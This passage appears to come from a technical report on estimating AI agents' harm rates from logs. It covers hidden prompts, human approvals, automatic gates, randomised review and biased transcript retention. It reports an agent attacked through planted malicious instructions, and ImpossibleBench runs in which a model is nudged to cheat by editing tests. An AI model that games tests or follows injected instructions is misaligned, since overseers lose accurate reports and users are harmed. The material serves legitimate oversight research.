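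Providers can also remove text, so the log may hold more than the agent received. With Anthropic's optional context editing, the server clears old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude, while the developer's copy of the conversation stays complete. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The response includes the number of results cleared but doesn't identify them. Because the server clears the oldest first, an analyst who knows the settings can usually work out which ones are missing. Removed reasoning is harder to trace, because if a developer switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's server may disable thinking for that request or strip out reasoning blocks without returning an error. The model may therefore not have received every reasoning block that appears in a logged request.

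| Missing from the log, or from what the agent read | Does it have a connection to harm apart from the action? |
|---|---|
| System prompt or instruction file | Yes, if it describes the system, the user or the task; no, if it is the same in every run or assigned at random |
| Retrieved document | Yes, if it reports facts about the system that the rest of the log lacks |
| Memory file | Usually, because it describes the same user or system in earlier runs |
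| Tool definitions | Yes, if the developer grants tools according to risk, such as deletion only where backups exist |
| Compacted history | Only if it preserves facts from text that the log has lost |
| Reasoning | Only if it preserves facts from text that the log has lost |
| Text that the provider removed | No, because the log still has it, but a probability recomputed from the full log is wrong |

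Leaving reasoning and summaries out of the log is less serious because a model produces them from its input and random draws. If the log holds the entire input, the hidden reasoning can't contain further facts about the system, and it affects harm only through the agent's actions. But if the input included an unlogged prompt, the reasoning may repeat its contents long after the prompt has left the context.

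### Why a saved probability still works

When the old agent drew an action, its model had computed the probability from everything it read, including the text that the log later lost. If the harness stored that number, the log contains $\mu(a \mid x,u)$ even though it doesn't contain $u$. With the weight $W = \pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x,u)$, the average weighted harm is

$$E[WY] = \sum_x p(x)\sum_u p(u \mid x)\sum_a \mu(a \mid x,u)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x,u)}\,q(x,u,a).$$

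The two copies of $\mu(a \mid x,u)$ cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\sum_u p(u \mid x)\,q(x,u,a).$$

This is the new agent's true harm rate, because the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ whatever the hidden situation. The analyst does not need to know what the missing text was or how many versions of it existed.

The proof uses two conditions. The new agent must not read the missing text, since otherwise its probability would also depend on $u$. In every hidden context, the old agent must have had some chance of taking each action that the new agent might take, since otherwise there is nothing to cancel. The proof does not need to assume separately that hidden confounders are absent, because once the model has computed its probabilities, the only other influence on the draw is a random number independent of the system's state. *Logging Policy Design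 for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) relies on the same fact for systems whose designer chooses the probabilities and randomizes accordingly. The argument does not extend to a person who vetoes some commands, because no saved token probability reflects what that person knew.

In the example, the saved probabilities give scratch deletions a weight of 0.10/0.038 = 2.6 and production deletions a weight of 0.10/0.002 = 50. The 50 harmful scratch deletions then count as 132, the 10 production deletions as 500 and the harmful safe choices as 90. The total is 722 in 10,000, or 7.2%.

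The saved probabilities also show that the log is missing something. Among runs that look identical in the log, the probability of deletion is 3.8% in some and 0.2% in others. The numerical noise described in the previous section is far too small to explain this 19-fold difference.

However, the estimate is now much less precise. Its standard error rises from about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, because about ten production deletions account for most of the estimate and each moves it by half a point. About 7% of such logs would contain five or fewer of these deletions, and the estimate would then typically fall below the 5% ceiling. The 95% upper limit is 9.8% with the normal approximation and 15.9% with the empirical Bernstein bound. This agent should fail, but with weights as large as 50, the empirical Bernstein margin would exceed 4 points for any agent, however safe. Reducing the standard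 error to 0.4 points again would take about 160,000 runs.

Saving the prompt as well would be far better. The analyst could then measure the harm after a deletion separately on each kind of system (26.3% from 190 runs and 100% from 10) and average the two. The standard error would be about 0.2 points, because chance variation in the number of production deletions would no longer matter much.

The second condition fails if the prompt stopped the old agent from ever deleting in production. Suppose it deleted in 4% of scratch runs and no production runs, and harm followed 30% of those deletions. A deletion in production would still always cause harm, so the new agent's true harm rate would be 7.4%, but the estimate with saved probabilities would be 2.4%. The problem would be visible in the average weight, which would be 0.95 instead of 1, with a sampling error of only about 0.002.

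Reasoning often violates the same condition, because it may have already determined the tool call by the time the model writes it. In an earlier example, the old agent planned a clean-up in 5% of runs, deleted a directory in 40% of those and never deleted otherwise. The saved probability of each deletion is then 40%, the weight is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and the estimated harm rate is about 1.1% instead of 3.9%. The repair works for text that the agent was given, but the analyst still has to average over reasoning that the agent wrote itself or count it as part of the action.

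### Why estimated probabilities do not share this protection

Without saved probabilities, an analyst can estimate how often the old agent took each action in situations that look alike in the log. In the example, a classifier trained on the log would predict a 2% chance of deletion. That is the correct average, but it gives every deletion a weight of 5 and so produces 3.9% again. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues distinguish the probability of an action given the hidden factor from the probability averaged over that factor. The standard weighting formula is valid with the averaged probability only if there is no hidden confounding.

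Estimated propensities are common in practice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a pilot in which classifiers predicted a health coach's choice of tool and style from features of the conversation and the user, and these predictions served as propensities. Their average calibration error against observed frequencies was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for styles. Checking calibration is worthwhile, but it can't detect a hidden confounder. The 2% prediction in the running example is perfectly calibrated even though a confounder is missing from the log.

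A more elaborate estimator doesn't help either. Doubly robust methods combine a model of the agent's choices with a model of the outcomes and give the right answer if either model is correct. freeCodeCamp demonstrates this on simulated data about users who chose to turn on an agent mode. Those users completed 21 percentage points more tasks than other users, but the mode added only 8, because heavy users were more likely both to turn it on and to finish their tasks. Adjusting for how heavily people used the product brought the estimate to 8.5 points, which was possible because the data included that variable. When the log lacks the prompt, neither model can adjust for it, and in the running example both would give 3.9%.

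The choice between models can be confounded in the same way, for instance if users send their hardest tasks to the strongest model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) examines this problem for language models and notes that standard off-policy methods assume it does not occur. The paper draws on methods that combine ordinary logs with randomized data.

Simulating the environment, as Liu and colleagues do, removes the need for recorded action probabilities but does not remove confounding. A simulator trained on the example log would learn that 30% of deletions cause harm, because nothing in the log distinguishes a production system from a scratch one.

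Running the old model again on the visible text gives the probability that it would delete if it had received no system prompt, which could be 6% or 0.5%. This is not a valid propensity, because it is neither the agent's probability of deleting when it acted nor the average of that probability over the system prompts it actually had.

### Hidden information over many steps

A prompt that the agent reads once can influence every later decision, because encrypted reasoning, summaries and memory files pass its content on. Even small effects on single decisions can therefore add up to a large bias. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a toy example in which a hidden factor alone determines the outcome. Harm occurs in half of the runs, whatever the agent does. The old agent chooses between A and B at every step, and it picks B 41% of the time in the harmful runs and 59% of the time in the harmless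 runs.

Now take a new agent that always picks B and has a true harm rate of 50%. An analyst who weights runs by the visible log would estimate 41% with one decision per run, but only 3% with ten, because the runs in which the old agent picked B ten times in a row are almost all harmless. Each added decision shrinks the estimated odds of harm by the same factor, and even unlimited data would not remove this error.

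Saved probabilities correct this too, since the cancellation works at every step. But the correction depends on harmful runs in which the old agent happened to pick B all ten times. A log of 10,000 runs contains 0.7 of these on average, so about half of such logs would have none. Each of these runs has a weight of about 6,700. Namkoong and colleagues therefore also study hidden factors that affect only one decision, for which they can compute useful bounds. A later section covers this case.

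A developer can limit how much hidden information carries over between turns. OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting can restrict the model to reasoning from the current turn, and Anthropic's context editing can clear reasoning from earlier turns. Neither helps much with an agent that works alone for hours, at least on Claude, because Anthropic counts a whole sequence of tool calls and results as one turn.

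### The new agent's probability needs the context too

So far, we have assumed that the new agent ignores the missing prompt. If it will receive the same kind of prompt in deployment, the correct weight is $\pi(a \mid x,u)/\mu(a \mid x,u)$, and the analyst can't compute the numerator without $u$, even with the old agent's saved probabilities. The table shows three new agents that each delete in 10% of runs overall.

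| New agent's deletions on scratch systems | On production systems | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.2% |
| 0% | 20% | 10.9% |

The first agent deletes five times as often as the old one on both kinds of system, so the naive weight of 5 happens to be right. Combining the saved probabilities with an overall rate of 10% would produce the wrong figure for this agent, 7.2%. An analyst who knows only the overall rate can't tell these agents apart.

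If the new model already exists while the old agent is running, the developer can give it the same live context and have it compute its own probability of taking each action the old agent takes. The developer then has to log only the old agent's probability and the new model's, and doesn't have to keep the sensitive text. For models that don't exist yet, someone has to keep the text.

Keeping encrypted reasoning is often not enough, because only the original developer may be able to use it. On several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the model can read a block of reasoning only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the server drops reasoning from an unlinked account without returning an error, so an outside auditor's replay would lack it even on the same model. Redacting the log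 before the replay can also make requests fail. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for newer accounts on some other models, this happens when the prompt, tools or messages before a block of reasoning have changed, unless the auditor agrees to leave that reasoning out.

Planning an upgrade also requires knowing which models can read each other's reasoning. Anthropic lets Opus 5.5 read reasoning from Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, and lets Fable 5.2 read reasoning from Opus 5.5 on some platforms. But even when the new agent can read the logged reasoning, the old agent wrote it, and in deployment the new agent would read its own. Where earlier reasoning stays in context, the weight must therefore also include the probability of that reasoning. Neither company's interface returns this probability for its reasoning models.

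### An allowance for omitted history

A hidden prompt that only changes the agent's choices can't bias the certificate of Baheri and Wei, which uses no action probabilities. The certificate does rely on its list of yes-or-no facts being complete, but Baheri and Wei also give a version for when this is only approximately true. The developer declares a tolerance $\eta$. For any two histories that agree on the listed facts, the probabilities of the possible next states may differ by at most $\eta$ in total, adding up the absolute differences. The certified limit on harm then rises by at most

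$$\frac{T\eta}{2},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The reason is that a total difference of $\eta$ can move at most $\eta/2$ of probability from safe outcomes to dangerous ones at each step.

With ten steps and a 5% ceiling, a tolerance of 0.01 could use up the entire ceiling, so declaring a small $\eta$ requires good evidence. Baheri and Wei propose a diagnostic that looks for this evidence in the log. For each combination of facts and tool call, it tests whether the next state also depends on the previous state. If it does, the list of facts is incomplete.

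In their file-system sandbox, the test found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations with enough data. The largest difference with the complete list of facts was 0.08, well within what chance produces. When they removed the fact that records whether the agent had obtained confirmation, 4 of the 7 combinations that could still be tested failed. The largest difference rose to 0.18, just above the 0.16 threshold for the top 5% of chance results. Declaring even 0.08 as $\eta$ would raise the limit by as much as 40 percentage points over ten steps.

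Baheri and Wei conclude that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". It covers only situations that occurred in the log, and it can't detect a dependence that doesn't show up in the previous state. Also testing for dependence on the previous action revealed a larger difference, 0.63, but split the data so finely that only 2 of the 7 combinations failed. If a developer adds facts to the list after seeing the results, the certificate should use a separate set of logs.

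In the running example, the agent makes only one decision, so there is no previous state to test, and the diagnostic would miss the difference between scratch and production systems. No useful tolerance could cover that difference either, because the outcomes of a deletion on the two kinds of system differ by 1.47 in total, out of a maximum of 2. The developer has to know that the distinction matters and add "is a production system" to the list of facts.

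## Accounting for human approvals, interruptions and automatic blocks

A saved token probability describes what the model proposed, and a proposal doesn't always run. A person may reject it, edit it, interrupt the agent or take over the task. A gate, meaning a rule or a second model that checks proposals, may block it. Harm depends on the action that runs. If $v$ is everything the reviewer knew, the probability of that action is

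$$P(a \text{ runs} \mid x, v) = \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid x)\,k(a \mid a', x, v),$$

where $k$ is the chance that the reviewer turns the proposal $a'$ into the executed action $a$. If reviewers only approve or reject, this is the model's probability of proposing the action times the chance of approval. Logs rarely contain the chance of approval, and it often depends on things that only the reviewer knew, such as that a colleague still needs the directory.

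If a user changes `rm -rf build` to `mv build trash`, the log may show the second command as the agent's, although the model never sampled it. The weight should then exclude that command's probability under either model, and the same applies to commands a person types after taking over. Instructions that arrive mid-run, which OpenAI supports on GPT-6 as "mid-turn steering", become part of the model's input, so the log must record exactly when they arrived.

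What a log records also depends on where it is kept. A log kept by the tools records only the actions that ran. A provider's log records what the model proposed, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that customers may have human review further downstream that the company can't observe.

### Reviewers who stop most of the harm

Suppose people reviewed the old agent's commands in the running example. They rejected 80% of the destructive commands that would have caused harm and approved everything else, and no harm followed a rejection.

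| | Proposed | Stopped | Executed | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive, would cause harm | 60 | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Destructive, harmless | 140 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Safe choice | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 | 98 |

The new agent still proposes the destructive command five times as often. The 12 harmful deletions therefore count as 60 and the harmful safe choices as 90, which gives an estimated harm rate of 1.5%. The agent would pass a 3% ceiling on this estimate, even though its true rate would be 3.9% if it ran unattended.

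If the harness logs only the actions that ran, and the agent switches to the safe choice after a rejection, the 48 stopped runs look like ordinary safe runs. The estimate is still 1.5%, but the average weight drops from 1 to 0.98. That drop is about four times the sampling error of about 0.005, a clear sign that something intervened between the model's choice and the logged action.

Whether 1.5% is right or wrong depends on what the certificate covers, and there are three ways to treat the reviewers.

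| Treatment of the intervention | What the certificate covers | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | The new agent under the same oversight | Every proposal, including rejected ones, and the model's probability for it |
| Part of the policy | The new agent under different oversight or none | Also the chance of approval, given everything the reviewer knew |
| A randomised treatment | The new agent with or without the intervention | Also the outcome and probability of a coin flip that decided whether to intervene |

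### Oversight as part of the environment

If the analyst compares the two models' probabilities for each proposal, the reviewers' responses cancel out of the weight, just as the file system's responses do, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the reviewers knew. The 1.5% figure is then correct, provided the same kind of people review the new agent in the same way.

The new agent may change how human reviewers behave, because it produces more risky proposals and possibly more prompts. Most evidence for this comes from coding agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject plans more often, 39% of the time.

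Most permission prompts are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands reviewers stop. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful, but the decline within a session suggests that users scrutinize each prompt less when an agent asks more often.

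Many actions never reach a reviewer. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. Among active command-line users, 43% have rules that let an interpreter such as Python run without asking, which in practice allows almost any command. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how a user can approve a type of action for the rest of a session. Later actions of that type then have a 100% chance of approval, even though nobody has looked at them.

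If the new agent's harmful deletions are as easy to spot as the old one's, its harm rate is 0.9% plus 3% times the share of those deletions that isn't stopped. The table applies the measured rates to the running example.

| Oversight | Harmful deletions stopped | New agent's harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.9% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3.8% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 3.5% |
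| Reviewers in the example | 80% | 1.5% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% | 1.2% |

If the example's reviewers keep their 80% rate but a quarter of the new agent's sessions run without prompts, the harm rate is 2.1%.

Oversight also changes as users gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. On the company's public interface, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. A more capable agent that receives harder tasks may therefore get less supervision than a reader of the log would assume.

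People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Such interruptions still change the rest of the run. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and objected to its work or corrected it after about 46% of prompts.

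People can also intervene after the agent has finished. In the same data, only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits. If the harm is a security flaw in committed code, the user's choice of which code to keep is part of the oversight. That choice shifted during the study. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

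A software update can change how an agent's actions are reviewed. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so a log that spans the change mixes two kinds of review. For every action, the log must record the permission mode, the gate's version, and whether a person, a rule or a model let the action through.

When the agent chooses whether to ask for approval, the weight should include that choice as an action. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 includes prompts that make the model ask less often. A developer who adds one changes the target policy, even if the reviewers behave as before.

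### Why logs without a gate cannot show harm with one

Suppose the old agent ran without a gate and the new one will have one. If the gate ends the run when it blocks an action, the analyst can replay the old log up to that point, as described in the first section. But many gates let the agent continue. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the model to find a safer path, and it hands control to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Codex, a second model reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where commands run without approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer gives a reason for its decision, and after a denial the agent must find a "materially safer path" or ask the user.

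*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three. A log recorded without the reviewer doesn't show how the agent would react to a denial.

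Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that more data of the same kind can't close this gap. The proof uses two systems, each with two steps. In both, the first proposed action is harmful with probability $q$, and if that action runs, the second is always harmless. The two systems therefore produce identical logs when there is no gate. They differ only after a block, when system A proposes something harmless and system B proposes a new harmful action with probability $p$. Any judge scores don't help either, because they are the same for every action.

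For example, let $q$ be 10% and $p$ be 50%. Without a gate, both systems cause harm in 10% of runs. A gate that blocks the first action in each run and allows the second lowers the harm rate to zero in A and raises it to 50% in B. An analyst could not tell from the original logs which change to expect.

Ray's formal result concerns a related quantity, the smallest average number of harmless actions that a gate must block to eliminate harm. Because the scores are uninformative, the gate has to block every first action, which includes an average of $1-q$ harmless actions per run. This eliminates harm in A. In B the gate must also block the second action, which raises the average to $(1-q)+(1-p)$. With the numbers above, the averages are 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B. An estimator that uses only ungated runs and judge scores receives the same data from both systems, so it can't be right about both.

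Real agents can react to blocks in harmful ways too. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks that contained planted malicious instructions, with and without a gate. For one gate, the attack succeeded only with the gate off on 29 tasks and only with it on on 22 tasks. For a stricter gate, the counts were 34 and 5. If the agent samples its tokens, two runs of the same task can differ by chance, so some of these cases may not be due to the gate. Still, an analyst who took the ungated log and deleted the actions the gate would have blocked would miss every attack that succeeded only with the gate on.

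The analyst therefore needs some runs with the gate switched on, or reruns from saved states after a refusal, which a later section covers.

### Oversight as part of the policy

To certify the new agent for unattended use from a reviewed log, the analyst has to undo the reviewers' selection. The weight on an approved action becomes

$$W = \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)\,r(x, a, v)},$$

where $r$ is the chance of approval given everything the reviewer knew. In the example, $r$ is 20% for harmful deletions and 100% for harmless ones, so the weights are 25 and 5. The 12 harmful deletions then count as 300, and the estimate is 3.9%, as it should be. It is less precise, however, because only 12 runs now account for most of it. The standard error rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Even under the normal approximation the upper limit is 5.3%, so the agent fails a 5% ceiling that it actually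 meets.

Nobody could compute those weights in practice, because reviewers don't state a probability before they click. The log records only that they approved 152 of 200 deletions, or 76%. Using that average for every deletion gives a weight of 6.6 and an estimate of 1.7%, which is barely better than ignoring the reviewers. Whatever the reviewers knew about the danger of each command is a hidden confounder, and saved token probabilities can't correct for it.

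Comparing supervised and unsupervised sessions has the same weakness. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the project, and the flagging could also work differently in the two groups. We therefore can't infer from this comparison what would have happened in the same sessions under the other mode.

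Automatic gates are easier to account for than people because the log can hold everything they used. The classifier behind auto mode originally received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own text and the tools' output so that neither could mislead it. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and, before commands that could discard uncommitted work, the repository's current state. If the log keeps all of this input and the classifier's version and settings, the gate's decision uses no information missing from the log. An analyst who has the classifier could rerun it many times to see how often it approves the action.

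If a gate always blocks a certain action, the coverage condition is not met, even if the gate is well documented. If the reviewers in the example had stopped every harmful deletion, the estimate would have been 0.9%, and no reweighting could have recovered the other 3 percentage points.

One safe approach is to count every run with a block as harmful. If the log records rejected proposals, this adds the 48 stopped deletions to the 12 that ran and gives an estimate of 3.9%. If the reviewers had also rejected 14 harmless deletions, the estimate would be 4.6%. In longer runs, the weight needs to cover only the steps up to and including the first blocked proposal, because a supervised and an unsupervised agent behave identically until then.

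Counting every intervention as harmful works only when interventions are rare. At Gusto, one of the companies Anthropic describes, the classifier denies an action in about 10% of sessions. Counting those sessions as harmful would give even the existing agent a harm rate of 10% or more, twice the ceiling. Interruptions could inflate the rate further. If each turn independently has a 5% chance of being interrupted by the user, 64% of 20-turn sessions will contain at least one interruption.

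### Randomising the intervention

A coin flip supplies the probability that a human reviewer can't. Sawarni and colleagues, whose coin flips the first section described, have the harness freeze the proposal and record the history before each flip, and let the agent continue afterwards. They use these data to estimate three quantities:

- the effect of one intervention when later ones remain random
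- the effect of one intervention when none follow
- the effect of a rule, such as "review every order cancellation", compared with never intervening

The first is the easiest to estimate. Let $Y$ be the outcome of the run and $A$ equal 1 if the coin called for an intervention. Let $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ be predictions of the outcome with and without it, from a model trained on other runs. Each eligible point then contributes

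$$\hat m_1 - \hat m_0 + 2A\,(Y - \hat m_1) - 2(1-A)(Y - \hat m_0),$$

and the estimate is the average of these values. The predictions reduce noise. If they are wrong, the last two terms correct them on average, because the chance of intervention is exactly one half.

Rules for a whole run are harder. Ordinary importance weighting for "never intervene" could use only the runs in which every coin came up the same way. With ten eligible points, that is one run in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues instead model the effect $b_d(H_t)$ of an intervention after history $H_t$, when the rule $d$ governs everything that follows. The rule's average outcome is then

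$$V(d) = E\Big[Y + \sum_t \big(d(H_t) - A_t\big)\,b_d(H_t)\Big],$$

where $d(H_t)$ is 1 if the rule would intervene. For "never intervene", this subtracts the estimated effect of every intervention that took place.

All three quantities rely on four assumptions. The recorded run must be the one that those coin flips would produce (consistency). Given the history, each flip must be independent of what would happen next under either assignment (sequential exchangeability), which the design guarantees. Every assignment that the analysis needs must have had some chance of occurring (positivity). One run must not affect another (no interference). The reviewers in the study were language models, which don't get tired, but with human reviewers the last assumption is doubtful, since prompts in one run could make a person less attentive in the next.

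Estimating the second and third quantities also requires a correct model of the effects. Sawarni and colleagues assume that each effect is a weighted sum of features they chose by hand, such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call failed. If that model is wrong, the confidence intervals may contain the true effect less often than they should.

One of the three benchmarks used to test the method was τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles orders for simulated customers. GPT-6 Luna reviewed the agent's proposed tool calls and could approve them, replace them or suggest a question for the customer. The test measured task success over 2,280 runs for each of two agents. Review helped GPT-5 nano both on calls that read data and on calls that changed it. For individual tools, the intervals for the effect of review were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included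 zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all reading calls was close to zero, although review helped on calls that looked up account details.

Sawarni and colleagues also checked the effect model directly in the Retail experiment. They ran GPT-5 nano under nine review rules, 456 times each, and compared the measured gains with those estimated from the randomised runs. Both the measured and estimated gains were positive for all nine rules, and the measured gain fell within the estimated interval for eight.

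ToolSandbox simulates a phone, and its score measures how closely the agent meets the requirements of each task. This experiment had 3,096 runs per agent, again with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer. The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, includes coding problems whose tests contradict each other, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The intervention was an attack. After a failed submission, Qwen3.5 Flash received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The analysis covered 1,218 runs, and the outcome was whether a violation was detected.

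| Benchmark and situation | Effect of intervening | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5 nano: time and calculation calls | +1.8 score points | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5 nano: constructing a timestamp | +6.9 score points | 1.2 to 12.6 |
| ImpossibleBench: after the first failed attempt | +3.3 percentage points | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| ImpossibleBench: after the fifth, with one attempt left | +9.4 percentage points | 2.9 to 15.9 |
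| ImpossibleBench: fewer than 50% of tests pass | +0.3 percentage points | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| ImpossibleBench: at least 80% but not all tests pass | +5.7 percentage points | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The timestamp result needs confirmation. The intervals for ToolSandbox's 49 groups of calls are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so two or three would exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect. In ImpossibleBench, the contrast between low and high pass rates is fairly well supported, but the contrast between the first and fifth attempts is less so because their intervals overlap substantially.

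Sawarni and colleagues tested small models on benchmarks that frontier models may already have saturated, so these effects may differ in size for stronger agents. Certifying a new agent also requires combining the coin's probability with the model's propensity.

In the running example, suppose a coin flip sends half of the proposed deletions to the reviewers and the other half run without review. About 30 of the unreviewed deletions are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.10/(0.02 × 0.5) = 10, so they count as about 300, and the estimate for unattended use is 3.9%. Its upper limit is 4.8% under the normal approximation, just below the ceiling. The reviewers miss six harmful deletions in their half. With the same weight, the estimate for use under the same review is 1.5%. One log therefore supports both certificates, even if nobody knows why the reviewers approved what they did.

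Skipping review by coin flip also lets through harm that the reviewers would have stopped. In this log, 36 harmful deletions run instead of 12. Skipping review for a tenth of the deletions would add about five harmful ones instead of 24, but the weight on each unreviewed deletion would rise to 50. The experiments by Sawarni and colleagues avoided this harm because the customers, phones and coding tests were all simulated.

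## Checking for missing, redacted and cut-off transcripts

Randomising an intervention removes doubt about why it happened, but the analyst still sees only the runs whose records survived. Records of harmful runs may survive more or less often than records of harmless ones. A command that deletes the wrong directory can also delete the log, and a safety team may keep alarming transcripts for years while routine ones expire. These are examples of outcome-dependent selection, in which whether a transcript is kept, or kept whole, is related to whether harm occurred. Such selection can invalidate any certificate based on logs, even a certificate for the old agent itself, which does not require propensities.

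### The harm rate among kept transcripts

Let $h$ be the true harm rate, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the chances that the log keeps a harmful run and a harmless one. The harm rate among the kept transcripts is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{h\,r_1}{h\,r_1 + (1-h)\,r_0}.$$

Selection multiplies the odds of harm by $r_1/r_0$, so only the ratio matters. Losing half of all runs at random makes the log smaller but doesn't bias it. The table applies the formula to the running example, where the old agent's harm rate is 1.58% and the new agent's is 3.9%.

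| What the log keeps | Old agent's apparent harm rate | New agent's estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1.58% | 3.9% |
| Half of the harmful runs, all harmless ones | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| All harmful runs, a tenth of the harmless ones | 13.8% | 34% |

The propensities are correct in every row, but they account for how often the old agent chose each action, not for how often the resulting runs were kept. The new agent's estimate is therefore wrong by the same factor as the old agent's, $r_1/P(\text{kept})$. In the second row, even the empirical Bernstein limit, 3.2%, is below the true rate. The average weight is a weak sign of the problem, since it falls only from 1 to 0.988, about twice its sampling error.

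Randomising the choice of action stops hidden confounders from influencing it, but the selection of transcripts happens after the outcome and can bias even a perfectly randomised experiment.

Losses that depend only on the action are easier to repair. Suppose the log loses half of all deletions, whether or not they caused harm. Weighting with the saved propensities then gives a harm rate of 2.4% instead of 3.9%, because there are too few deletions to weight. But the harm rates for each choice are still correct, at 30% after a deletion and 1% after the alternative, and combining them with the new agent's probabilities gives 3.9%. If the log loses mainly harmful deletions, the 30% is wrong too.

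### Retention rules

Someone who relies on a provider's copy of the transcripts can get only those the provider still keeps under its retention rules. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API inputs and outputs automatically within 30 days. If a classifier flags a conversation as violating the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

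Customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. Under this arrangement too, Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless it authorises otherwise. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests.

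OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and also offers zero retention. For some zero-retention customers, it reserves the right to apply "Safety Retention", which keeps only content its classifiers flag as a possible violation.

An archive of flagged conversations can greatly overstate harm. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, and everything else expires after 30 days. The old agent's harm rate in the remaining transcripts is then 56%. The archive can also understate harm, because these classifiers flag violations of a usage policy. An agent that deletes the wrong directory by accident may violate no policy, so its transcript would expire with the harmless ones.

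Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving the records to their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes monitoring data that stays in the customer's cloud account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which the provider learns only the category and severity of an alert. An outside auditor would then have to get the transcripts from the company that wants the certificate, and that company could leave some out. The auditor could use the provider's billing records to check how many requests the transcripts should include.

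Privacy rules can also select on the outcome. Users whose data an agent has exposed have more reason than others to ask for deletion. A filter that discards every transcript containing personal data will discard many of the runs in which the agent leaked some. If the filter instead replaces each password with a placeholder before anyone checks for harm, an email that leaked a password will look harmless.

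### Runs that stop early or go ungraded

A crash, a time limit or a token limit can end a run before its outcome is known. If the new agent will run under the same limit, a run that stops there is complete, because nothing more would have happened in deployment. If the limit applied only to the test or to the size of the log, any later harm is missing from the transcript. Interruptions by users and blocks by gates also cut runs short, and the previous section explained how to treat them.

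How the harness records an unfinished run can matter as much as the loss itself. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an example in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on customer service for a simulated airline. The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent calls a terminating tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. One general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. Only 51% of its conversations received a grade, and the leaderboard stored the rest as failures. On the tasks that Liu examined, grading the remaining conversations raised the agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed a 13-point gap with a purpose-built agent.

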